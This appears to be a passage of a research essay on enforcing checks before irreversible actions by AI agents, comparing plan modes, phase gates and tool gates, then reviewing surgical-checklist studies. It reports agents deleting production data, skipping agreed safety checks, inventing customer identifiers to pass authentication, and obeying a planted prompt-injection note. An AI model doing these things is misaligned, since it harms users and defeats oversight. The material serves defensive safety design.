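Plan mode relies on the user to catch what the agent missed. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint* about how they review plans. Six described skimming the plan, limiting their time on it or passing through it, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

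Even a careful reader can miss a problem, because a plan shows only what the agent found. One practitioner described a plan that depended on an impossible network connection. The reason it was impossible was recorded deep in another team's wiki. In the migration, if the agent doesn't discover that billing uses the column, its plan looks just as complete as it would if billing didn't use it.

Felder and colleagues built a plan viewer, Waypoint, that marks the agent's assumptions and lets the user reject or comment on them one by one. In a study with 16 developers, they compared it with the plan modes of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. The developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with Waypoint and six times without. They also became more willing to let the agent carry out the plan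 unsupervised, although they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code.

The researchers then had agents carry out the accepted plans. With Waypoint, the agents followed 31 of the 33 assessable requests that developers had added to the plans, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary modes. In most of the seven failures in the ordinary modes, the agent skipped a test or other check it had agreed to run. Even an attentive reviewer can therefore approve a plan because it includes a safety check that the agent then skips.

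People may also trust a plan because it reads well. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used agents for simulated everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Involving them in the planning did not make their trust match how well the agent performed, and the researchers suspect that plausible plans misled them. Some automated systems have no reviewer at all. When Gemini CLI runs without a user present, it automatically approves its own exit from plan mode and switches to a mode in which it acts without asking.

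### When the plan no longer fits

The system can also change after the agent has inspected it. Suppose the agent finds on Friday that no program reads the old column, on Saturday a colleague installs a sales report that reads it, and on Monday the user approves the plan. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use, a familiar source of security flaws in ordinary software. Plan mode widens the gap because, after the check, the agent must write the plan and the user must review and approve it before the agent can act.

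Having the agent read everything again does not necessarily fix this, because it can still follow a plan based on the old information. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) proposes recording which facts a plan depends on and checking them just before the agent acts. If a fact has changed, the system asks for a new plan, and if it cannot check a fact, it blocks the action.

The harness also has to determine which changes matter. A simple method is to compare version numbers and refuse to act if anything has changed since the agent looked. In the migration, that would block the deletion if somebody had merely corrected a customer's phone number. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, contrast this with checking, just before the write, whether the facts that make the action safe still hold. Here the harness would check again, immediately before the deletion, whether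 any program still reads the column.

That solution works if the dangerous action is in the plan, but the PocketOS deletion would not have been. Cursor now offers a plan mode, described in its *Plan Mode*, in which the agent researches the code, asks questions and writes a plan, and the user clicks to build it. If the PocketOS agent had started that way, its plan would have described a routine job in staging, and Crane would have had no reason to reject it. The agent decided to delete a volume only after it ran into the credential mismatch. Planning would have been over by then, and the agent would have had no reason during planning to look up what deleting a volume does.

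A thorough planning phase might have tested the login and found the mismatch early. But an agent cannot test for every obstacle in advance, and approving a plan does not confine the agent to the steps in it. According to Anthropic, approving a plan in Claude Code moves the whole session into a mode that permits edits, where either the user confirms each edit or the second model reviews actions. If the user started with the bypass option, approval can switch off nearly all further prompts.

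Agents often depart from their plans. When Oota and colleagues gave a written plan to an ordinary ReAct agent, it completed the planned steps in order in 12 to 45 per cent of runs on three benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark, and in 42 to 68 per cent on a fourth. With plans of more than ten steps, the share was at most about 11 per cent on the first three benchmarks and about 5 to 33 per cent on the fourth. The measure allowed any number of extra actions between the planned steps, so an agent could have deleted a production volume along the way and still counted as following its plan.

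Software that forces the agent to follow a planning structure can improve results. Oota and colleagues used this approach to raise the success rate on simulated household tasks from 0.48 to 0.92. However, the structure that worked best on those tasks carried out several complete plans separately and kept the best outcome, which is impossible when a step deletes live data.

An agent can also go back to planning when something unexpected happens. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes an agent that can call its planner again after a failed test or a conflict between software packages. But the agent decides whether the surprise is serious enough to replan, and the PocketOS agent apparently thought its deletion was a minor repair in staging. To prevent the loss, the harness would have had to require a new investigation when the agent tried to delete the volume, whether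 or not the agent thought it needed one.

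## Where must the requirement be enforced so that an agent cannot skip it?

A developer can require an agent to check something before it acts by writing the requirement into the model's prompt. The harness can also enforce the requirement with a phase gate or a tool gate. A phase gate, such as plan mode, limits the agent's tools according to the stage of work the harness has recorded. A tool gate blocks a particular call until a stated condition holds.

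### One rule, enforced three ways

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tests all three on the same rule, which requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before any write action. The tests use the simulated bank from the τ-Knowledge benchmark, where agents handle 97 customer requests such as disputing a transaction or closing an account. Verification is itself a tool call, so the harness has a record of whether it succeeded. A task counted as completed only if the agent made every required call and left the bank's database in the correct state.

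Five models attempted the tasks in three versions:

- **No added enforcement.** The agent had the benchmark's ordinary prompt and every tool.
- **Written instructions.** The prompt also contained three files, about 3,500 words in total, on banking procedures, talking to customers and searching the bank's documents.
- **Phase gate.** A program moved the agent through greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation, and offered it only the tools for the current phase. If the agent reached execution with an unverified customer, the program sent it back to verification.

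After the phase gate gave disappointing results, Lim and colleagues built a tool gate and tested it on one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The agent kept all its tools and chose its own order of work, but the harness intercepted any write attempted before a successful identity check and returned an instruction to verify the customer first.

| Model | Enforcement | Tasks with an unauthorized write | Tasks completed | Agent's cost per task |
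|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | None added | 41.7% | 25.0% | $0.092 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Written instructions | 15.6% | 15.6% | $0.110 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Phase gate | 11.7% | 5.3% | $0.084 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | None added | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Written instructions | 5.4% | 48.4% | $0.012 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Phase gate | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Tool gate | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

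In these runs, the prompt already contained every bank document the task required.

With written instructions, Haiku 4.5, the model that broke the rule most often, stopped breaking it in 29 tasks and started breaking it in four others. But it also completed fewer tasks, and it still made an unauthorized write in about one task in six. The drop in completed tasks may be avoidable. When Haiku had to search for the documents itself, the instructions cut unauthorized writes from 12.5 to 1.0 per cent of tasks without changing its success rate, which was only 6.2 per cent. Lim and colleagues suggest that instructions help when they contain information the agent lacks and may distract it when it already has that information.

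The instructions had no significant effect on models that nearly always verified customers anyway. An instruction can also drop out of the model's context, as it did in the inbox incident.

### Why the phase gate failed

On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a phase gate prevented no more unauthorized writes than having no gate, and it cut the success rate by more than half. This happened even though ordinary code applies the gate, which makes it look stricter than an instruction.

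The code checked the identity record only when it was deciding which phase came next, not when the agent made a write. It also had to infer the phase from signs such as whether the agent had looked up a customer. If it wrongly classified the agent as giving general advice or confirming finished work, a write could go through with the customer still unverified. When DeepSeek-v4-Flash searched for its own documents, the phase gate added an unauthorized write to six tasks and removed none.

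The phases also got in the way of legitimate work. With the phase gate, DeepSeek-v4-Pro made at least four failed calls in a row to the same tool in 6.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 1.1 per cent without it. The share of its writes with the correct details fell from 72.2 to 53.3 per cent. Lim and colleagues blame the limits on tools in each phase and the repeated prompts when the model's reply was not the type the program expected.

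The tool gate had neither problem, because it did not depend on identifying the agent's stage. None of the 467 writes DeepSeek-v4-Pro made with this gate came before verification, as the code guarantees. The more informative result is that the success rate did not fall. It rose from 46.2 to 49.0 per cent, which could easily be chance.

The tool gate raised the agent's average cost per task from $0.009 to $0.022. Lim and colleagues attribute this to longer runs, since the agent has to go back and verify the customer. That probably doesn't fully explain the increase. Without the gate, only four of 93 tasks contained an early write, so each of those would have had to cost about 30 cents more to account for the difference, which is more than 30 times the average cost without the gate. An extra 1.3 cents per task is a small expense for a bank, but it would matter more to a company that ran millions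 of cheap tasks.

### How far the bank experiment can be trusted

The tool gate result comes from one model in one simulated business, with a single attempt at each task. DeepSeek-v4-Pro was an easy case because it rarely broke the rule even without the gate. Haiku would have been a harder test. A tool gate would certainly have stopped its early writes, but nobody knows whether Haiku would have gone on to verify the customer and finish the job or become stuck.

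The definition of a write matters too. Lim and colleagues counted transferring a customer to a human employee as a write, so some of the violations may have been harmless. A gate on every write would presumably also stop an agent from transferring a customer it could not identify, even though a transfer is often the right choice in that case.

The violation rates depend on which model plays the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash made an unauthorized write in 32.0 per cent of tasks when a weak model played the customer, and in 10.4 per cent when a stronger one did. Written instructions appeared to help greatly with the weak customer model but not at all with the stronger one. Haiku's rate was high with both simulated customers it was tested with, at 34.7 and 41.7 per cent. A bank could not assume that either model would behave the same with its real customers.

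Lim and colleagues also tried three small open models without a gate. These models seldom got far enough to break the rule. They made about one write for every two or three tasks, while the larger models made at least 3.5 writes per task. Gemma-4 ran out of steps in 82 of its 92 runs, and in each of those it repeated an identical call at least five times. In one task, all 27 of its tool calls were the same lookup of one customer's name.

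A gate that only blocks writes would not prevent repeated lookups, and Gemma-4 would have seemed thorough under a rule that counted them. A harness that requires investigation therefore also needs a limit on repeated calls, and should stop the agent or bring in a person when that limit is reached.

### How a tool gate decides

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, sorts safety checks by when they happen. Software can check a complete plan before the agent starts, check each action just before it runs (as a tool gate does), or examine the record afterwards, when it is too late to prevent harm.

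Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, describe a gate whose rules are written in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. In their example, an online shop's agent is arranging an exchange. It reads a note that an attacker has planted in a tool's output, claiming that the customer has agreed to pay the price difference with a particular gift card. The card is the attacker's. Without a gate, the agent makes the exchange as the note asks. With one, the harness does the following:

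1. **It intercepts the call.** The agent proposes the exchange as it would any other tool call, and the harness holds it before it reaches the shop's system.
2. **It establishes the facts.** The harness reads the order, its owner and the customer's payment methods from the shop's database. It also searches its own log for a confirmation from the customer.
3. **It tests the condition.** Here two requirements fail, because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the gift card is not on the account.
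4. **It allows the call or returns a reason.** The exchange doesn't run, and the agent receives the names of the failed rules with a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. Once the customer has confirmed, the agent can make a new call, which the gate tests again from the beginning.

The full test combines three types of rule:

allow = (at least one permission applies) and (every relevant requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no rule failed to evaluate)

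The gate also refuses a call when the data it needs is missing or garbled. For example, if the harness cannot read an order's status, the gate refuses to exchange the order, because it may have been cancelled and exchanging cancelled orders is prohibited.

### What counts as a fact

The agent's own statements do not count as evidence in this gate, because an agent that has read the planted note may sincerely report that the customer agreed. This also guards against ordinary mistakes, such as the PocketOS agent's apparent belief that the volume belonged to staging.

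Sankar and colleagues attach a revision to each set of facts to catch any that have gone out of date since the check. The revision is a kind of fingerprint of the data the decision depends on. A customer's confirmation can be used only once, and only for the exact action, details and revision the customer saw. If the order changes after the customer confirms, the agent has to ask again.

The harness also logs an approved call before running it. If a payment server doesn't respond, the log shows an unresolved payment, and the gate blocks a second attempt that could charge the customer twice.

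The log lets rules require investigation directly. One airline rule stops an agent from cancelling a flight before looking up its details. Such a rule can require a successful read of the same reservation, so that looking up a different one doesn't count. In tests on simulated shop, airline and telecoms tasks, the gate stopped 1,702 calls, 411 of which came too early. Most of these early calls were attempts to act before authenticating the customer or reading the relevant record. However, 164 of the 411 broke no rules except two that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the businesses' own policies. The log also cannot show whether the agent considered what it read.

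None of the 1,702 calls ran. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. Average task success was 72.7 per cent without a gate, 68.9 per cent with a gate that returned only a notice that the call had not run, and 70.9 per cent with one that also returned the reason. The 1.8-point difference between no gate and a gate that returns the reason could be chance.

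Giving reasons for denials also reduced pointless repetition. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent. That share should not be close to 100 per cent, because many of the denied actions should never be carried out.

The correctness proof shows that the gate allows a call only when the rules permit it, but not that the rules are right or the facts true. In these tests, another language model stood in for the screen on which customers confirm an action, and it sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly. When that happened, the gate followed its rules and let the call through.

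### From a written policy to a condition

Most organizations already have policies, but they are written in sentences rather than code. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model once, in advance, to translate a policy into rules. Each rule lists the tools it covers, a condition that ordinary code can test, and the policy sentence it came from. The gate then applies the rules without a language model, and its decisions take microseconds. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent the policy sentence behind the rule. Like LeanGuard, it takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages.

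A rule can block an action while a condition holds (a prohibition) or until a condition holds (a precondition). The two work differently when a fact is missing. If the harness has no record of whether a customer has confirmed a cancellation, a prohibition on cancelling "if the customer has not confirmed" doesn't stop the agent, whereas a precondition blocks the cancellation until a confirmation is on record. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for anything that needs approval.

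The language model's translations of policies into rules were often unusable. A shop's policy told agents to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The model's rule blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so no customer could ever be authenticated. Another draft required the customer's approval for eight read-only tools, so the agent would have had to ask permission to check a flight's status.

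Simple software can find such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools, for example to spot a rule that blocks the only tools able to satisfy it. When Yu and colleagues switched these checks off, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five shop rules could not work.

A telecoms rule failed more subtly. The policy said to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, which is the kind of requirement a designer might want to enforce. The translated rule instead prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they made sense. It passed all the structural checks. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in tasks the agent had completed successfully. Anyone who writes a gate by hand could run the same test before switching it on.

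With the repaired rules, violations by an agent based on a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent of write calls on airline tasks, and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent on shop tasks. Yu and colleagues measured this with hand-written rules separate from those the gate enforced. If one reads the policy as letting a single "yes" from the customer cover several changes announced together, the starting figures are 36.8 and 13.6 per cent, and the improvement is smaller but still large.

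With the gate, the share of airline tasks completed rose from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent and the share of shop tasks completed fell from 52.4 to 50.2 per cent, though either change could be due to chance. The airline agent carried out 116 writes instead of 353, and the gate refused another 226 attempts.

The remaining errors include blocking permitted actions and missing parts of the policy. The airline policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights but allows passengers to pay for a better cabin. The compiled rule blocked these upgrades too. The translation also produced no candidate rules from two of the eight sections of the airline policy and four of the 12 sections of the shop policy. A gate does not flag policy sentences it fails to enforce, so somebody has to compare the rules with the policy.

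A condition can also be too strict for the work. In a workplace chat benchmark, Yu and colleagues enforced a rule that the agent could write only to people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. The rule stopped every planted attack, but it cut success on ordinary tasks from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent because many of them depended on something the agent had found by reading, such as a link a colleague had posted. An agent under such a rule can investigate freely but can hardly use what it finds. The rule suits payments much better, because the user has usually named the recipient.

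### A valid command for the wrong database

Some checks need no policy. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks, before a shell command runs, whether its syntax is correct, whether the program it calls is installed, and whether that program has the options the command uses. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. Each command typically took under three milliseconds to check.

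All the false alarms came from the check on options, which relies on help pages that the program could not always read completely. The other two checks caught half of the invalid commands without flagging any valid ones. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command that fails either of those two checks and only warning the agent about unfamiliar options.

The invalid commands were made by damaging valid ones. Althoubi also tried 42 commands that a Claude model had written, and all were valid, so the 95.8 per cent may be a poor guide to the mistakes agents make. An invalid command usually produces an error message anyway, which the agent can read and use to correct the command.

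A valid command can do much more damage. The Prisma command that emptied 22 tables would have passed all three checks, because only the database address was wrong. Althoubi acknowledges that such checks cannot recognize a valid command with a harmful effect. To stop the Prisma command, a gate would have had to compare its database address with the live database's.

Althoubi's tests on code edits suggest that wrong targets are easier to catch when an agent must quote the text it is replacing. Some coding agents instead specify an edit by line number, such as replacing lines 40 to 52. If someone has added a line higher up in the file since the agent read it, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. A shift of one line silently corrupted the file in 99.1 per cent of trials. When an agent quotes the text and the software requires an exact and unique match, an outdated quotation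 matches nothing, so the file stays unchanged and the agent gets an error.

Like an edit by line number, the PocketOS deletion request contained nothing that the server could check the volume ID against. If Railway had also required the environment's name, the agent would presumably have written "staging", and the server could have found the mismatch in its own records and refused. An agent's belief is useless as evidence that an action is safe, but a gate can still require the agent to state it and then check whether the records contradict it.

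### Ways around the gate

Sankar and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every action that matters passes through the gate. A gate attached to a "delete volume" tool in the harness would not have intercepted the PocketOS request, which went straight to Railway's API. A harness can close such routes by blocking general-purpose tools whose effects it can't predict, as LeanGuard did with shell commands in a test of its resistance to attacks. But a coding agent can do little without a shell, so its harness would instead have to restrict which servers shell commands could reach or keep powerful tokens where those commands couldn't access them.

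An agent may also find another unsafe route after a refusal. Dantas and colleagues studied customer service tasks in which a gate blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. This is a strong reason not to judge a gate by the number of calls it blocks, although it comes from a single study.

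Yu and colleagues found the opposite when they counted tasks completed without a violation. With their gate, the share of these tasks rose from 32.4 to 47.6 per cent for the airline and from 41.0 to 47.8 per cent for the shop, although the shop's gain nearly disappears if one "yes" can cover several changes. A gate seems to work best when the agent has a legitimate way to meet the condition. In the simulated bank, for example, the agent only had to verify the customer and try again.

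For a deletion, the safest place to enforce the requirement is the system that holds the data, because every deletion request must reach it. Railway's server could check what a volume was attached to before deleting it, regardless of whether the request came from Cursor, another company's agent or a person. The server has no record of what the user asked for or what the agent has read, so the harness still has to enforce any condition that depends on the conversation.

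## What happened when hospitals made checklists compulsory?

Hospitals required checks before irreversible surgical actions long before anyone built a gate for an AI agent. The best-known requirement is the World Health Organization (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist. Researchers have studied it in hundreds of thousands of operations but still disagree about how well it works. Their studies measured deaths and infections, whereas tests of AI agents mostly measure scores on simulated tasks.

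### Three pauses

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) lists the checklist's 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points. Some items confirm a fact that somebody can see or look up, and others get people to talk to each other.

| Pause | Items that confirm a fact | Items that prompt communication |
|---|---|---|
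| Sign in, before anaesthesia | The patient's identity and consent; the operation and its site; a working oxygen monitor; breathing risks; preparation for heavy bleeding | Everyone learns of any known allergy |
| Time out, before the first cut | Identity, operation and site again; antibiotics within the past hour; the right scans on display; sterile equipment | Everyone gives their name and role; the surgeon describes the critical steps and likely blood loss; anaesthetists and nurses raise concerns |
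| Sign out, before the patient leaves | Counts of needles, sponges and instruments; the label on any specimen; the name of the operation for the record | The team discusses equipment faults and the patient's recovery |

The time out happens immediately before the irreversible step, as a tool gate would, and the answers to several of its questions could stop the operation. But nothing physically prevents a surgeon from cutting with an item still open, so stopping depends on someone in the room speaking up and the surgeon listening.

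### Eight hospitals

Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania, and compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The WHO estimated that worldwide use would prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks.

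The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so it cannot separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes in the same months. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this problem and found that changes in the mix of operations did not explain the result. They could not rule out a Hawthorne effect, in which people do better work because they know they are being studied. The improvement was no smaller when the data collector was out of the room, but the staff still knew about the study.

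The researchers tracked six safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent. The share who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 per cent. Three hospitals achieved this by giving the drugs in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common, so they changed their routines as well as adding a question to the checklist.

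The results from individual hospitals fit this explanation less well. One hospital in a richer country gave all six measures to 94.1 per cent of patients before the checklist and 94.2 per cent afterwards, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. A hospital in a poorer country raised that share from 46.7 to 92.1 per cent, and its complication rate fell by about the same amount, from 12.4 to 8.0 per cent. The first hospital's improvement could be due to better communication, which the six measures barely covered, or to chance, or to something unrelated to the checklist.

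### Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario, Canada, required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used the province's records to study 101 hospitals. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period that ended three months before the checklist was introduced with another that began three months after. The two periods covered 109,341 and 106,370 operations.

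Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and either change could be due to chance. No hospital had a clear change in deaths. Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. Unplanned returns to the operating room became rarer and deep vein blood clots became more common, but comparing this many outcomes will usually turn up a few differences in each direction.

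In *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016) expected children to have fewer complications after checklists became compulsory, but found no improvement. The adjusted odds ratio for complications was 1.01, where 1 means no difference.

### Did the teams use the checklist?

In an editorial published alongside the Ontario study, Harvard patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed because "it was not actually used", according to MDedge's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

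Ontario's hospitals reported 92 per cent use of the checklist in the spring of 2010 and at least 98 per cent from then on. Each hospital supplied its own figure, usually from a coordinator such as an operating-room nurse. Nobody audited the figures, according to *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, an essay published by Longwoods and written by the surgeon Bryce Taylor and three coauthors. Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's hospital and recalled surgeons there who needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously.

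Levy and colleagues compared a children's hospital's checklist records with direct observation in *Implementing a surgical checklist: more than checking a box* (2012). The hospital had recorded full compliance with the check before the first cut. In the 142 operations that observers watched, teams completed an average of four of the 13 items, and no team completed all of them.

Figures from elsewhere also fall well below Ontario's, although they measure different things.

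| Place | Who recorded it | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | The hospitals themselves | Checklist performed | 92%, then at least 98% |
| Two Norwegian hospitals | Nurses in the operating room | All three pauses completed | 73% |
| One Dutch hospital | Researchers studying its patients | Checklist fully completed | 39% |
| British hospitals | Observers | Compliance before surgery | 55% |
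| British hospitals | Observers | Compliance after surgery | 9% |

Sources differ on what the lowest figure, 9 per cent, measures. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the team behind the WHO checklist, cites it in *When checklists work and when they don't*, a reply to the Ontario study, as the share of British cases in which staff followed "critical elements". MDedge reports that it applies only to the check after surgery, and gives 55 per cent for the check before surgery. Skipping the final check is still a lapse, but that check comes too late to prevent an operation on the wrong side.

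The Dutch hospital's results, which appear to be the strongest evidence that full use of the checklist saves lives, probably overstate its benefit. Urbach and colleagues report that after the checklist became mandatory, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower than before among patients whose teams completed it. The odds were 16 per cent higher when teams completed only part of it, a difference that could be chance, and 57 per cent higher when they left it out. The checklist's introduction is unlikely to have harmed patients whose teams didn't use it. A better explanation is that teams skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die anyway. Any comparison of completed with uncompleted checklists will therefore overstate the benefit in the same way.

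Many Ontario teams probably rushed or skipped items, though nobody measured this. Gawande compares the study to a drug trial that never established whether patients took the drug. That is a fair objection to concluding that the checklist itself does nothing. It is a much weaker defence of the mandate, because a mandate's effect depends on how hospitals carry it out. The study tested Ontario's policy, which included a public target but no audit and no required team training.

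Gawande also overstates how little Ontario's hospitals did to introduce the checklist. He says there was no team training or local adaptation, but 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used an educational programme or other special measure, and nine had written their own version. The quality of those programmes is unknown.

### Too small or too soon?

Gawande also complains that the study was too small to detect a real benefit. Deaths fell by 9 per cent in relative terms, and many of the operations carried almost no risk of death, including the eye operations that made up about a fifth of the total.

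Urbach and colleagues put the odds ratio for death at 0.91, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The data are compatible with effects ranging from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. This range includes benefits that would be worth having, but not the halving of deaths that the eight-hospital study had led people to expect. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real and the checklist caused it, the checklist prevented one death in about 1,700 operations. Using Taylor's figure of two minutes per operation, that is about 56 hours of a surgical team's time for each death prevented.

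Taylor and colleagues go further and say, with "93% confidence", that 70 people died in Ontario because teams did not use the checklist. They get the 93% by misreading the study's P value of 0.07, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time if nothing had changed. It does not give the probability that the checklist saved anyone. When Urbach and colleagues also adjusted for neighbourhood income, the P value rose to 0.13.

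The objection about timing is weaker. Gawande argues that three months is too soon, since deaths at American veterans' hospitals took about that long to start falling after a similar programme. But Haynes and colleagues began collecting their "after" data in the first week of checklist use and still found a large drop. Gawande answers that a few operating rooms with eager leaders can change in weeks, but a whole province cannot. That is plausible, but if it is true, the original result does not predict what a mandate will achieve. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results, and hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that waited.

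### Were the early gains inflated?

Urbach and colleagues answered their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They noted that almost everyone had looked for a fault in Ontario's hospitals or in the study, and few had considered that the original estimate, that checklists halved deaths, might be wrong. That reduction was larger than the combined effect of the checklist's components, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Canadian hospitals had also been marking the surgical site and monitoring patients' oxygen for years, so staff were already doing several of the items on the checklist.

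Gawande was the senior author of the eight-hospital study, and Taylor and one coauthor, Richard Reznick, had led its Toronto site. These ties matter a little in weighing their arguments. Taylor's essay also wrongly calls the study "controlled". Neither point makes the essay's criticisms of the Ontario records wrong, and Taylor had seen those operating rooms firsthand.

Assigning the checklist at random would be the best way to settle the matter. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, came close in two Norwegian hospitals in 2009 and 2010. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the intervention, in random order. Five surgical specialties, including orthopaedics and neurosurgery, started using the checklist three to four weeks apart. The researchers could compare each specialty's results before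 and after it started, and use the specialties still waiting to check whether results were improving anyway.

Complications fell from 19.9 per cent of 2,212 operations without the checklist to 12.4 per cent of 3,083 operations after its introduction. The rate was 11.5 per cent among the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three of the checklist's pauses. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but that drop could be due to chance. Patients went home 0.8 days earlier on average, and operations took no longer.

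This is the best evidence that the checklist can reduce complications, but with only five specialties, a random order cannot balance the groups well. Orthopaedic operations made up 33 per cent of the total before the checklist and 55 per cent after, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and still found that the odds of a complication were almost twice as high without the checklist. However, the adjusted comparison leaves out the 820 operations where the team skipped some or all of the checklist. The 12.4 per cent figure includes those operations but is not adjusted for the mix of operations. If Norwegian teams also skipped the checklist for their sickest patients, the adjusted result overstates its benefit.

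A smaller trial in India randomized 700 individual patients. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reports that deaths, bleeding and wound problems were less common in the trial's checklist group, but the overall complication rate was no lower. The same surgical teams treated both groups, so habits from one could have carried over to the other.

### Training, time and a comparison group

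Supporters of the checklist often point to the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which paired it with far more preparation than Ontario required. *Team Training Slashes Surgical Morbidity, Study Says* (Guilford-Blake, 2010) describes how clinicians at 74 hospitals learned to hold briefings before surgery and debriefings afterward, guided by a checklist that each site could modify. They also practised recognizing warning signs and stepping back to reassess.

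Neily and colleagues (2010) compared these hospitals with 34 others that had not yet had the training. Deaths fell 18 per cent in the trained hospitals, from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations a year, and about 7 per cent in the untrained ones, from 15 to 14. Gawande wrongly describes the 18 per cent as a fall "compared to controls". Part of the difference between the groups could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. When Neily and colleagues matched similar hospitals, deaths still fell about 50 per cent more in those with training, and each additional quarter of the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. Cardiovascular Business' *JAMA*, a news report on the study, quotes the researchers' view that briefings demand "more active participation" than staff sometimes give a checklist alone. Some of the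 benefit may also have come from the debriefings, which gave staff a chance to get broken equipment fixed.

Scotland introduced the surgical checklist over several years, with local champions and continuous monitoring. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, summarizes a 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues that covered all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. Before the checklist, the death rate among surgical patients was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year. It fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. The death rate among other patients did not change in this way, so a general improvement in hospital care is an unlikely explanation. However, the checklist was one part of a national safety programme, and the study's figures cannot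 be used to separate its effect from that of the other parts.

Compared with Scotland, Ontario looks less like a failure. Its death rate fell by 0.06 points in about nine months, counting from the middle of one period to the middle of the other, which is at least as fast as Scotland's fell. The patients differed, and Ontario's rate may already have been falling. But although the two places improved at a similar pace, Scotland became the standard example of success and Ontario the standard example of failure, largely because Scotland had 14 years of data and Ontario had six months.

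The Ontario data and the weaknesses of the early studies are good reasons to reject the claim that a checklist halves deaths. There is reasonable evidence of a smaller benefit, mainly fewer complications, where teams had training and used the whole list. It is still unclear whether a mandate alone achieves even that.

More recent reviews do not resolve this. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* again links checklists to fewer complications and deaths across many specialties. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery* gave particular weight to landmark trials and selected its studies partly by citation count, which favours the famous eight-hospital study whatever its flaws. Both are narrative reviews, which discuss chosen studies without pooling their results.

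### More checks, the same number of deaths

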